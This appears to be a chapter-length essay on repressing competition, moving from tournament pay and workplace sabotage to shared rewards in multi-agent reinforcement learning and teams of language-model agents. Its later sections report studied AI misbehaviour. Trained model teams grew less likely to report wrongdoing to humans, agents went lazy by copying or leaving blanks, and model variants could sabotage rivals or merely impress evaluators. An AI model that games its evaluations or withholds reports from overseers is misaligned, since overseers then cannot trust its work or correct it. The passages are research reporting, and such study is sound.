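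Enforcers may favor themselves even when nobody bribes them. Chen, Lian and Zheng (2023), in *Self-serving reward and punishment*, had third parties reward or punish other people's generosity and selfishness. When the third parties' own interests matched or conflicted with those of the person they were judging, their rewards and punishments shifted away from what people considered legitimate.

Unequal strength doesn't necessarily make punishment more useful. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) paired strong and weak players in a repeated game. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated. Adding punishment brought no further benefit and sometimes provoked retaliation. This suggests that strength alone does not make someone a good enforcer, but it doesn't refute Frank's model, in which the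 strong police a whole group and shares become more equal.

The choice of enforcers may matter as much as their incentives. *Cheating at the Top* found that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than holding power did. If so, a selection process that favors dominant people could pick enforcers who were prone to cheating before they gained any power.

Real police officers did better in an experiment reported in *Norm Enforcement in Social Dilemmas* (Dickinson, Masclet and Villeval, 2014). The experiment put newly appointed French police commissioners in groups of five with other participants, mostly engineering and business students. In one game, players contributed to a common pool, and in another they withdrew from it. In some rounds, any player could spend one unit to take two from another player. The students did not know they were playing with police.

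The commissioners cooperated more than the students in both games and paid more of the cost of punishing. Their presence raised the group's total earnings, but they didn't earn more than the other players. When the groups voted on whether to use rewards or sanctions, all types of participant tended to prefer rewards, but commissioners with some experience on the job were more likely than the others to vote for sanctions.

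The commissioners resemble what Hurwicz calls "intervenors", people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to restrain others. A few of them could end the regress, since nobody would need to watch them. The experiment doesn't show whether the police force attracted such people or trained them, and no one in it offered the commissioners a bribe.

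## Tournaments, team pay and sabotage in organizations

Many firms deliberately create the kind of competition that the herders hired guards to stop. An employer who pays the best worker more than the rest hopes everyone will work harder to come first, but workers can also come first by making their colleagues do worse.

### Paying by rank

In a rank-order tournament, pay depends on who produces more, regardless of the margin. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked out how hard people compete in one. Suppose a dairy hires two equally able herders to tend separate herds. Whoever delivers more milk over the season gets a prize of W₁, and the other gets a smaller prize, W₂. Each herder's output is the result of effort, e, plus luck. At equilibrium, both choose the effort at which

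(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = C′(e)

The right-hand side is the burden of producing one more liter. On the left, W₁ − W₂ is the prize gap, and g(0) is how much an extra liter raises the chance of winning when the herders are evenly matched. If luck adds or subtracts up to 60 liters for each herder, with every amount equally likely, g(0) is 1/120. With a prize gap worth 120 liters, producing another liter therefore raises a herder's expected prize by the value of one liter, which is also what the dairy gains. Both herders work until the burden of producing one more liter equals the liter's value, which is the efficient amount of work.

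The prizes affect effort only through the gap between them, so adding the same sum to both would attract more applicants but wouldn't make anyone work harder. When luck matters more, the dairy needs a larger gap, because effort then has less influence on who wins.

A piece rate, which pays herders for every liter, would produce the same effort if they didn't mind risk. For Lazear and Rosen, the advantage of tournaments is that an employer can often tell who did better without knowing how much each person contributed. They also use tournaments to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, though the person's skill hasn't tripled. The prospect of that salary has motivated everyone in more junior positions.

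In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström concluded that comparing workers is useful only for the information it provides and that "competition per se is worthless." If a drought affects two herds equally, for example, comparing the herders removes the drought's effect from the measure of their effort.

### The same reward for sabotage

Now suppose that each herder can open the other's gate at night and let some cows wander off. If s is the milk that a herder destroys in this way, the two outputs are

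q₁ = e₁ − s₂ + luck₁

q₂ = e₂ − s₁ + luck₂

The first herder wins if q₁ is greater than q₂, which means that

(e₁ + s₁) − (e₂ + s₂) > luck₂ − luck₁

A herder's effort and sabotage affect the contest only through their sum, so destroying a liter of the rival's milk improves the herder's chances exactly as much as producing an extra liter. The reward for either is the prize gap multiplied by g(0), so halving the gap halves the incentive for both.

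How far effort and sabotage then fall depends on how quickly each becomes harder as it increases. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) describes an experiment in which the burden is e²/70 for effort e and s²/20 for sabotage s. The table uses these burdens, which make effort 7/24 of the gap and sabotage 1/12. All figures are in liters per herder, or their equivalent.

| Prize gap | Effort | Sabotage | Output | Burden of effort and sabotage | Output minus burden |
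|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120, sabotage impossible | 35 | 0 | 35 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 120 | 35 | 10 | 25 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once sabotage is possible, halving the gap from 120 to 60 also halves output. But the herders and the dairy are better off overall, because the herders' burden falls by three quarters. The best gap in this example is about 67.

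This is the reasoning behind pay compression, the narrowing of pay differences between workers. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) noted that personnel managers defend equal pay as a way to avoid disharmony, although it might just as easily disappoint the better workers. He argued that when pay depends on how workers compare with one another, compression reduces behavior that harms the firm, so some compression is efficient among the workers being compared. The case is strongest where members can affect one another's work. Herders on separate mountains could compete for a large prize without sabotage because they are too far apart to tamper with each other's gates.

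Leveling has a drawback here that it didn't have in Frank's model, where members had no useful work to neglect. In the dairy, the same prize motivates both sabotage and useful work, so removing it entirely leaves the herders with no reason to do either.

Policing can avoid this trade-off. If a watchdog made sabotage twice as burdensome, each herder would destroy 5 liters instead of 10 and work as hard as before. With the full gap of 120, output minus burden would be 10 liters, more than any compression could achieve, though the herders would also have to feed the dog. A watchdog helps less against subtle sabotage. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) describes how Microsoft ranked employees against their peers, and some reportedly withheld information to keep colleagues from getting ahead.

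When there are three or more contestants, they tend to sabotage the most able of their rivals, who are the greatest threat. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a study of judo world championships in which higher-ranked athletes were more often the targets of illegal obstruction. If talented people expect this, they may stay out of the contest or avoid taking an early lead. A firm that ranks its staff to find the best can therefore drive them away or lead them to hide their ability.

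Bose, Pal and Sappington (2010) showed in *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* that team members can also have a reason to sabotage one another, because doing so can lead the employer to choose a pay scheme that suits the saboteur better. The employer can remove this reason by committing to pay everyone the same, even when some members are more able and contribute more.

### Why sharing everything is not enough

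The dairy could abandon the tournament and let its herders share the milk. If they split it equally, they would neglect some useful work, as they neglected the ditch. A cleverer rule for dividing the milk might seem able to solve this problem.

Rasmusen (1987) calls a contract "budget-balancing" if it gives all of the team's output to its members. Holmström proved that no such contract can get every member to choose the efficient effort when pay depends only on total output.

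Border's *Moral hazard in teams* sets out the proof step by step, and it works by contradiction. Suppose ten herders are all working efficiently, so that the last liter each produces takes almost exactly a liter's worth of effort. Any of them could slack off just enough to lower the total by one liter, saving nearly a liter's worth of effort. To prevent this, the rule must reduce the slacker's share by at least that much. But the rule depends only on the total, so it can't single out the slacker and must reduce all ten shares by nearly a liter. The reductions would then add up to nearly ten liters. But if the herders always divide everything they produce, the reductions must add up to exactly the one liter the group lost.

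Equal prospects would avoid this result only if someone could observe who worked and how hard, and the theorem assumes that nobody can.

### An outsider who keeps the difference

The other solution is to stop dividing all the milk. Suppose each of the ten herders can dig a ditch, which takes effort worth one liter of milk and adds five liters to the yield. Ten ditches would raise the total from 1,000 liters to 1,050. An outsider takes all the milk and promises to give each herder the total minus 945 liters.

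If everyone digs, each herder gets 105 liters and the outsider keeps nothing. If one herder doesn't dig, the total is 1,045 liters and each of the ten gets 100. The shirker saves effort worth one liter but loses five liters of milk, so digging is worthwhile for every herder, whatever the others do. The outsider keeps 45 liters for each missing ditch. Someone in this role is called a budget breaker, because they allow total payments to differ from output.

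The herders would struggle to run this scheme on their own, because after one of them shirked, they would have to pour away 45 liters of milk that all ten would prefer to drink.

An outsider solves that problem but brings back the one with the guards. The outsider gains 45 liters when a ditch is missing, and so would profit by bribing a herder with five liters to leave one undug. The herder would end up one liter better off than by digging, and the outsider would still make 40. The scheme also works badly when the yield depends partly on luck. If good weather raised the yield to 1,100 liters, the outsider would owe the herders 1,550.

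An outsider can instead watch the herders work and pay them for their effort. Lazear and Rosen consider this the best arrangement where monitoring is cheap and reliable. Tournaments and team pay are attractive mainly where monitoring is expensive or unreliable.

### Less help and more undercounting

Sabotage is hard to study in firms because saboteurs hide it, so some researchers study helping instead. In *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, Drago and Garvey (1998) used a survey of Australian workers to compare how much they helped others in their work groups. Where promotion incentives were strong, workers helped less and put more effort into their own tasks, as the tournament model predicts. Piece rates and profit-sharing seemed to make little difference.

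Harbring and Irlenbusch caution that the questions about how inclined colleagues were to help were sensitive, and that company culture could have influenced the workers' answers. In *Helpless in finance*, Brown and Heywood (2009) report similar evidence from a survey of finance workers. Workers on individual performance pay who said they didn't help colleagues earned significantly more, as did workers whose colleagues helped them. Neither survey measured the group's total output.

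*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) reports an experiment in which 160 students, in sessions of eight, spent 30 minutes preparing letters and hand-addressing the envelopes. Each student then counted the others' envelopes and rated their quality, and a US Postal Service letter carrier later assessed the envelopes independently. Under piece rates, students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. In the tournament, the most productive student also received a $25 bonus. In some sessions a supervisor alone determined the results, while in others the rivals' ratings counted too.

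When only the supervisor's assessment counted, the tournament increased production by about 1.1 envelopes per person over piece rates. When rivals' ratings also counted, students produced about 2.5 fewer envelopes than in that tournament, and significantly fewer than under piece rates. Their rivals credited them with about two fewer envelopes than the letter carrier did, after adjusting for quality. Only 60 percent of the students had expected an honest count. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that people worked less because they expected their rivals to cheat them.

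This supports the claim that less internal competition can raise a group's output, at least where members judge one another's work. In the same experiment, output rose under competition when sabotage couldn't affect the result, although part of the increase may have come from the extra money that the bonus added. Even when their ratings had no effect on anyone's pay, students in the tournament tended to underrate their rivals, whereas those on piece rates were slightly generous.

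### Sabotage in the laboratory

Harbring and Irlenbusch varied the prize gap in an experiment with 336 students. In each group of four, one student played the employer and three played workers for 30 rounds. The employer chose a total wage bill of 300 or 600 and a gap of zero to 192 between the winner's pay and the losers' pay. Each worker then chose an effort level of up to 100 and a sabotage level of up to 50. Sabotage reduced the output of both other workers.

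Effort and sabotage both increased with the gap, but less than the model predicted. For every 100 points added to the gap, effort rose by 11 instead of the predicted 29, and sabotage rose by 4 instead of 8. Since each act of sabotage hit two colleagues, most of the additional effort went to making up for the additional damage, and output rose by only 3 points.

In one version, all four players could send messages to the whole group. The table gives the averages per worker with and without this option.

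| | Effort | Sabotage | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages, equal pay | 24.9 | 5.7 | 13.6 |
| No messages, unequal pay | 37.9 | 11.0 | 16.0 |
| Messages, equal pay | 35.5 | 1.4 | 32.6 |
| Messages, unequal pay | 46.8 | 8.2 | 30.4 |

Without messages, equal pay reduced effort by about a third, and output was somewhat lower despite the drop in sabotage. Lazear's model predicts this loss, but it also predicts that workers on equal pay will make no effort at all, and these workers still made a good deal of effort. They also worked harder when the employer chose the larger wage bill, apparently to return the favor, though they didn't sabotage one another any less.

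When players could exchange messages, groups agreed on equal pay and high output, employers chose equal pay 60 percent of the time rather than 29 percent, and output roughly doubled. Equal pay doesn't fully explain the increase, because output was nearly as high in the rounds with unequal pay, and employers who could exchange messages also tended to pay more. The benefits of communication disappeared in the last round, when players no longer had any future cooperation to protect. Agreement and reciprocity seem to have produced much of the cooperation that equal shares produce in Frank's model.

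Calling destructive acts "sabotage" and describing the players as employer and employees reduced average sabotage from 9.5 to 7.1. The wording didn't change anyone's pay, so some participants evidently cared about what they were doing as well as what they would earn.

Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a test outside the laboratory, in professional football. When a win became worth three league points instead of two, Spanish teams fielded more attackers, but also more defenders, and committed more fouls. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the teams put more effort into both scoring and dirty play, with no net change in the number of goals.

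### Team pay in a garment plant

Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, studied a garment plant that switched over three years from paying each worker for their own output to paying each team for its joint output. Productivity rose by an average of 14 percent, whereas Holmström's theorem would lead one to expect output to fall after such a switch.

The gain was largest in the first teams and shrank as more people joined. Highly productive workers tended to join first, although many earned less as a result. Among teams of the same average ability, those with a wider mix of abilities produced more. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that members learned from one another and that teams used collaborative skills that are less useful when people work alone. These benefits evidently outweighed any free-riding.

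The plant is good evidence that team pay need not reduce output, but weaker evidence for the repression of competition. Under the old piece rates, a worker's pay didn't depend on doing better than colleagues, so nobody could gain a larger share by harming them. Team pay changed the reward for helping. The early volunteers may also have been unusually suited to teamwork, which would explain part of the decline in later teams.

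Sharing pay can raise output even when people don't collaborate. In an experiment described in *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers* (Freeman, Pan and colleagues, 2025), participants worked independently, and anyone could tell how much each had contributed. Teams that shared their earnings equally produced more than teams on piece rates or winner-take-all pay, although participants preferred piece rates. The less able workers accounted for the increase, and Freeman and colleagues suggest that they would have felt guilty about letting the others down.

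Unequal pay can also reduce output through resentment. Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2018), in *Relative Pay Comparisons in the Workplace*, randomly assigned teams either to equal daily wages or to wages that varied with members' earlier productivity. This let them compare people who earned the same amount but whose coworkers were paid differently. Their results imply that pay differences may harm output, attendance and group cohesion when workers can't easily see differences in productivity.

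A firm without individual incentives can also lose a lot of effort. *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?* (Miller, Petrie and Segal, 2019) reports a field experiment in which a tournament prize increased working time and effort by more than 80 percent compared with no explicit incentive. But piece rates and a tournament with a smaller prize produced similar effort. An employer that can measure individual output may therefore be able to keep most of the effort with piece rates, without making workers rivals.

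### Forced ranking

Some firms require managers to give each grade to a fixed proportion of employees. This limits the number of high grades, so one employee's success can reduce a colleague's chance of getting one. The best-known case is General Electric in the 1980s, where managers rated 20 percent of employees as top performers and 10 percent as poor ones, whom the company then fired.

*Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* describes an experiment in which forced ranking raised productivity by 6 to 12 percent compared with letting supervisors grade freely. The benefit was less clear among participants who had already worked under free grading, and forced ranking did harm when workers could easily sabotage one another. In a field study, Pull and Glökler (2020) likewise warn that forced ranking might make employees less cooperative.

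The study *Cut to the Curve* follows 6,740 employees of a multinational pharmaceutical company that tried to limit its top ratings to 20 percent of staff. In 2016, managers nominated 1,774 people for these ratings, and higher-level executives downgraded 251 of them to "Solid," the rating most employees received. The downgraded employees had earned about the same ratings in 2015 as those who kept their top rating, but they were at least 34 percent more likely to leave voluntarily.

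They left even though managers had shifted bonus money to them to make up for the lost rating. Their bonuses averaged about $40,500, compared with $29,400 for the top-rated group. The company also kept ratings separate from promotions and assured downgraded employees that their careers wouldn't suffer. The study measures departures, so it can't show whether competition for the top ratings made the remaining employees more productive. But it does show that employees valued the rating itself and that the company could not offset its loss by adjusting bonuses.

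People may even sabotage one another for rank alone. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment by Gary Charness and colleagues in which participants received a fixed wage however well they performed. Telling them how they ranked improved their performance significantly. When participants could also pay to damage one another's results, some did. Participants in this group put in significantly less effort than those who knew their rank but could not sabotage anyone.

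## Shared rewards and inequity aversion in multi-agent reinforcement learning

Employers can't equalize everything that workers compete for, but researchers who train software agents have more control. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and receives a number called a reward, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. When several agents learn at once, each has to adapt to others whose policies are also changing.

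Suppose ten such agents play the herders, and each one's reward is its own milk. Training then favors overgrazing, as natural selection does. Language models can also learn to be greedy, even though they start out with cooperative habits learned from people. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several models on three two-player games in which each player gains by being greedy, but both do better when neither is greedy than when both are. Each model learned only from its own reward, and in every game the average reward settled at the level that greedy players get.

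### One reward for the whole team

Designers can instead give every agent the sum of all the agents' rewards:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

When agents share a reward, taking a liter of milk from a teammate doesn't change an agent's reward. A herder who adds five cows to the original pasture now loses 50 liters instead of gaining 36.

Agents given a team reward also dig the ditch, which they did not do when the milk was split equally. A simulated agent's effort matters only if the designer subtracts it from the reward, and here it is subtracted from the team's total. Digging uses up one liter and adds five, so every agent's reward rises by four, including the digger's. A team reward therefore gives agents equal prospects, and none can gain by leaving useful work to the others. Team pay in firms splits only the output, not the effort.

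Agents trained on a team reward often leave the work to others anyway, because they fail to learn what would raise their reward.

### How agents become lazy

If an agent digs a ditch on the day that a teammate's mistake loses the team 50 liters, every agent's reward drops, and the algorithm makes digging less likely even though digging helped. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent's actions caused which part of the reward. Over many days such coincidences cancel out, but this takes longer in a larger team because more teammates add noise. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) found that filtering out the teammates' influence cut the noise in one agent's training signal to 41 percent of its original level in a team of three, and to 9 percent in a team of nine.

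Some agents stop contributing altogether. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a two-player soccer team whose reward is the number of goals. If one player becomes the better scorer first, the team does worse whenever the other player shoots, so the weaker player learns to avoid shooting. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem, although the weaker player holds back because that is best for the team at that moment, not to save effort. It then never gets the practice that would make it useful.

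Value decomposition, the remedy that Sunehag and colleagues propose, gives each agent its own estimate of the future reward that will follow from each possible action. For two agents, training adjusts the estimates so that their sum predicts the team reward:

Q ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

Here h is what an agent has observed so far and a is its action. Agent 1's estimate uses only agent 1's observations and actions, so it can't easily predict rewards that agent 2 brings in, and it comes to track agent 1's own contribution. After training, each agent picks the action with its highest estimate, and together these actions maximize the sum of the estimates.

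Sunehag and colleagues tested value decomposition in small maze games. In one, two agents fetched objects, and the team earned 3 points for each pickup and 5 for each delivery. The agents weren't told who had earned the points, but each agent's estimates mostly reflected the rewards it had brought in. Across seven tasks, teams using value decomposition did much better than agents that learned separately from the team reward, and better than a single program controlling both agents. On a map with one narrow corridor, though, an agent could become lazy unless both used the same network. The method also assumes that the agents' contributions add up, which fails for the two-ended ditch, where a lone digger achieves nothing.

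An older remedy, the difference reward, pays each agent

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

where G is the team's reward and G₋ᵢ is what the team would have earned if agent i had been absent or done something standard instead. If digging raises the total by four liters, the digger gets 4. If a teammate's mistake loses 50 liters that day, G and G₋ᵢ both fall by 50 and the digger still gets 4. Agent i can't affect G₋ᵢ, so the only way to raise its own reward is to raise the team's. Difference rewards can be very unequal, but no agent can increase its own at a teammate's expense.

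The hard part is finding out what would have happened without the agent. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) argues that this is easier for teams of language models when the written record of their work contains everything that affects what happens next, because researchers can then change one message and rerun the rest.

Ben-Gal and Tong compared a signal of this kind with the shared reward in a preregistered experiment, where nine-agent teams learned to solve school math problems. The contribution signal did better in 24 of 30 comparisons. It also allowed faster training. At one setting, accuracy collapsed in four of ten agents trained on the shared reward and in none trained on the contribution signal. In an earlier test with teams of three, where the shared reward is less noisy, no method was clearly better than the others.

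### Paying agents for displacing a teammate

Some systems have several models, or agents, answer the same question, and a program called a router picks one answer. One option is to reward only the agent whose answer the router picks. In an example from Ben-Gal and Tong, the router picks agent 1's answer 80 percent of the time and agent 2's the other 20 percent. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

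| Who is right | Team's expected reward | Agent 1's expected pay | Agent 1's contribution | Taken from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Agent 1's contribution is what the team would lose if agent 1 were absent and the router always used agent 2's answer. In every row, agent 1's reward equals its contribution plus what it takes from agent 2. When both are right, agent 1 contributes nothing but still receives 0.8. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this rule trains each agent to maximize its own reward from being picked, and that the resulting error equals the reward the agent takes from its competitors. In eight small systems where they could calculate the training exactly, agents rewarded this way always ended up with a lower team reward than agents trained on the shared reward.

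Fairer-looking rules can have the same fault. The Shapley value, from game theory, adds members to a team one at a time in every possible order and credits each with its average contribution. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) applies it to a run in which two members reported the same finding and a third made only wrong claims. The team reward gave the third member as much as the others. Shapley credit split the finding between the first two and deducted credit from each member for its own wrong claims. But a member that only repeats a colleague's finding gets half the credit for it while adding nothing to the team. Ben-Gal and Tong's results imply that Shapley credit stays in line with the team's reward if the calculation replaces missing members with what they would typically have produced, but may not if it deletes them.

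### Envy and guilt

All these methods need someone who controls every agent's reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, rejected the team reward partly for that reason, and partly because it assumes away what they wanted to study, which was how separate individuals come to cooperate. They started from a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike inequality in either direction:

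Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over the other N − 1 agents. The first subtracts a penalty for each agent doing better, weighted by α, which measures envy, and the second subtracts one for each agent doing worse, weighted by β, which measures guilt.

Suppose Ana gets 10 liters of milk and Ben gets 6. If Ana's guilt weight is one half, Ana's utility is 10 − ½ × 4 = 8, which is the average of the two. This holds whenever Ana is ahead, because

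r_Ana − ½(r_Ana − r_Ben) = ½(r_Ana + r_Ben)

Ana then has the same goal as an agent with a team reward. Taking another liter from Ben leaves Ana's utility at 8, while helping Ben produce two more liters raises it to 9. In a group of N agents, an agent who is ahead of everyone else aims to maximize the group's average reward if its guilt weight is (N − 1)/N, which is 0.8 in a group of five.

Ben is behind, so he feels no guilt. If his envy weight is also one half, his utility is 6 − ½ × 4 = 4, and it rises by half a liter for every liter that Ana loses, even if nobody gets the milk. He would give up as much as a third of a liter of his own milk to destroy a liter of Ana's. Envy therefore gives Ben a reason to lower the team's total, although it also makes him willing to punish Ana for overgrazing. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes a simpler reward called altruism,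 which mixes an agent's own reward with the group's average whether the agent is ahead or behind. If all the weight were on the average, Ben and Ana would have the same goal.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained small neural networks with these preferences in two video games for five players. In both, an apple is worth 1 point, and a player can give up 1 point to make another player lose 50.

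In Cleanup, apples grow only if players leave the orchard to clear waste from a river, which earns them no reward. This is the same problem as the ditch that the herders leave undug. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more of them nearby and never return to an area that players have stripped bare, so the danger is overharvesting, much like overgrazing a pasture.

Agents that cared only about their own apples did badly in both games. In Cleanup, guilt solved the problem without fines. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned regularly and the group collected many apples. Envy didn't help, because fining someone for not cleaning does little to teach them to clean. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but one envious agent among five was enough to protect the orchard by fining those who picked too much. Envy gave that agent its own motive to fine others, so second-order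 free-riding by the other four didn't matter.

Both solutions had drawbacks. The fines in Harvest wasted much of what the group had gained. Guilt in Cleanup worked only if most players had it, since players without it could exploit those with it.

Because the agents collected apples at different moments, Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older apples gradually counted less. The envy or guilt signal stopped helping when they delayed it, so part of its benefit came from penalizing agents immediately for behavior whose real harm came much later. A lead of one apple also reduced a guilty agent's reward at every step until the lead faded, which may be why a guilt weight of only 0.05 worked well.

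### Letting the preferences evolve

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) evolved these preferences instead of choosing them by hand, in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. Fifty agents played the same two games in groups of five. Each learned from its own apples plus an extra reward, which a tiny neural network calculated from how well all five players were doing. Selection gradually changed these networks.

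| Who played together | How selection judged reward networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | By one agent's own score | No better in Cleanup than having no network, moderately better in Harvest |
| Players who were similarly cooperative | By one agent's own score | High scores in both games |
| Random players, all with the same network | By the group's total score | High scores in both games |

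Kin selection theory would predict the second result, because grouping cooperators together raises relatedness. In the third arrangement, all the players in a game had the same reward network, so no network could outcompete another within the group. A network could spread only if its groups did well, which is what Gardner and Grafen's theorem requires. The players' policies were still selected for individual scores, so removing competition between the reward networks was enough to produce cooperation.

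The evolved preferences differed between games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to value other players' rewards, while Harvest seemed to require something more complicated. Wang and colleagues assumed that agents could see one another's rewards perfectly, which is rarely true outside a simulation.

### Language models trained together

Language models with separate owners can't easily share a reward. Piche and colleagues therefore used a method called Advantage Alignment to train self-interested models to cooperate without letting others exploit them. Training strengthens actions that benefit the partner if the model has recently done better than expected, and weakens them if it has done worse. The resulting models cooperated with cooperative partners and punished greedy ones, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with its reasoning effort set low, cooperated so readily that greedy models could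 exploit it. Advantage Alignment teaches reciprocity, and Piche and colleagues tested it only in pairs, where reciprocity works best.

Models with a single owner can share a reward, but some can still end up contributing little. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied pairs in which one agent plans how to solve a math problem and the other carries out the reasoning. During training, the reasoning agent increasingly left blanks or copied the planner. The researchers measured each agent's influence by hiding its message from the model and checking how much the next message changed. The reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero.

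Zhang and colleagues traced much of the problem to the training formula, which divides the learning signal by the number of turns in the conversation. Each turn gets a weight of a half if the conversation solves the problem in two turns, but only a quarter if it takes four. Training therefore favors anything that shortens conversations, including blank replies. They removed the division, gave extra credit for influential messages and taught the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work when necessary. The table gives average scores on seven math benchmarks for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

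| | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without training | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Pair with ordinary team training | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Single trained agent | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Pair trained by Zhang and colleagues' method | 58.4 | 62.5 |

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) counts lazy agents among five recurring failures in teams of language-model agents. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) credits each agent by comparing the team's result with the result when that agent is missing. This often helps, but the gains vary between models and datasets. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes another approach, in which a language model reads the whole conversation and judges what each agent contributed, though this could reward agents for impressing the judge.

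The strongest result so far comes from *Avalon-M1*, in which Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to run small organizations. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others, and they all learn from one collective reward, with no individual credit. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent. On a set of very hard mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 39.0 percent with eight hires and 23.8 percent alone. The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 to about 60 percent.

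Much of the advantage came from using more computation. A single agent that wrote as much text as the whole team recovered about four fifths of the gain, though it took about three times as long. A time limit during training may have helped prevent laziness, because a team with idle members gets less done before the deadline.

### What the trained agents want

The models may have offered help because they had come to care about their teammates, but training on a team reward doesn't guarantee this. The algorithm uses the reward only as a number for adjusting the model. A model trained this way might come to value the group's success, or it might learn to pursue whatever score its current task sets. Either kind of model would help its team in training, where helping always raises the reward. The two would behave differently only where a model could gain at the others' expense.

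Zarov and colleagues tested their model in such situations. In a public-goods game without punishment, copies of the model contributed an average of 81 percent of their points at training step 100 but only 31 percent at step 150. Contributions recovered to just over 50 percent by the end of training, about the same as at step 50. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout training. Much of the cooperation in this game was therefore enforced by punishment, even though the models had trained on a reward that made their interests identical.

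This may be because the models lost confidence in one another, and not necessarily because they became more selfish. In a stag hunt, everyone does best if all the players choose the risky option, but each can take a smaller guaranteed payoff instead. The share choosing the risky option fell from 98 to 56 percent over training, and the models' written reasoning mentioned safety more often but self-interest no more than before. Training with teammates who always share the same reward gives a model little practice in judging whom to trust when interests differ.

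Loyalty to the team may also harm people outside it. In three tests involving serious wrongdoing, the models almost always refused to take part. In two of the tests, however, they became less likely to report the problem to humans as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded reporting to anyone outside the organization, but their experiments don't isolate the cause.

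## Can AI developers play the repressing role?

Zarov and colleagues could give every copy of their model the same reward because they controlled all the copies. Developers have similar control over which models get copied, and a host animal has some control over the microbes that live in its body.

### Hosts that domesticate their microbes

Microbes inside a host compete to reach the next host. Frank describes microbes that disrupt the host's development as they move toward tissues from which they can leave. He calls it "domestication" when a powerful host represses this kind of competition, and he distinguishes two ways a host can do so.

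The host can block the harmful act by keeping the microbes where they are. A host that does this develops normally, so selection favors blocking. If blocking works well, the microbes may evolve to put fewer resources into getting around it and more into helping the host.

The host can also randomize which microbes it passes on. If it carries 1,000 and passes on 100 at random, each has a one-in-ten chance wherever it sits, so moving toward the exit no longer helps. But today's microbes have inherited the tendency to move, and they keep doing damage over the generations that tendency takes to fade. A host that randomizes may therefore gain nothing directly, a point Frank credits to a 1987 paper by Hoekstra. Frank thinks randomizing would spread only if groups of hosts competed strongly with one another long enough for their microbes to evolve.

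AI developers can use both blocking and randomizing. Denying an agent permission to overwrite another agent's files is a form of blocking, and it helps immediately because the product works better. Developers could randomize by picking which variants to copy by lottery. They can plan for a delayed benefit, which natural selection can't do, so Hoekstra's problem is less serious for them. But a developer that stops copying its best variant may lose its customers before any benefit arrives.

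### The case for developers in four steps

1. Developers decide which variants to copy, train further and deploy.
2. A behavior therefore can't spread by beating its neighbors unless developers allow it.
3. Behaviors therefore spread only by serving what developers select for.
4. What developers select for is the good of the whole collective, people included.

If every step holds, AI systems will come to work for the collective whatever they are like inside, much as fair meiosis makes a gene copy useful to the animal even though genes have no intentions. But the second step has a large exception, because developers usually do allow it.

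### Breeding is the opposite of leveling

Developers compare variants to find the best ones, as a dairy farmer might breed only from the two best of ten cows. The farmer deliberately gives the cows unequal chances of reproducing, whereas fair meiosis gives both copies of a gene the same chance of being passed on, regardless of how good either copy is.

Suppose a developer has ten variants and gives each a share of the next generation in proportion to its score. If every variant scores 10, each gets 10 percent. If one variant raises its score to 12.5, its share rises to 12.2 percent. It would get the same share by staying at 10 and lowering the other nine to 8 each. Breeding therefore rewards sabotage, as a tournament does, wherever variants can affect one another's results.

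Testing the variants separately would prevent most sabotage, but they would still compete for the evaluator's approval, which requires no contact between them. A variant that merely looks good to the evaluator can displace a better one.

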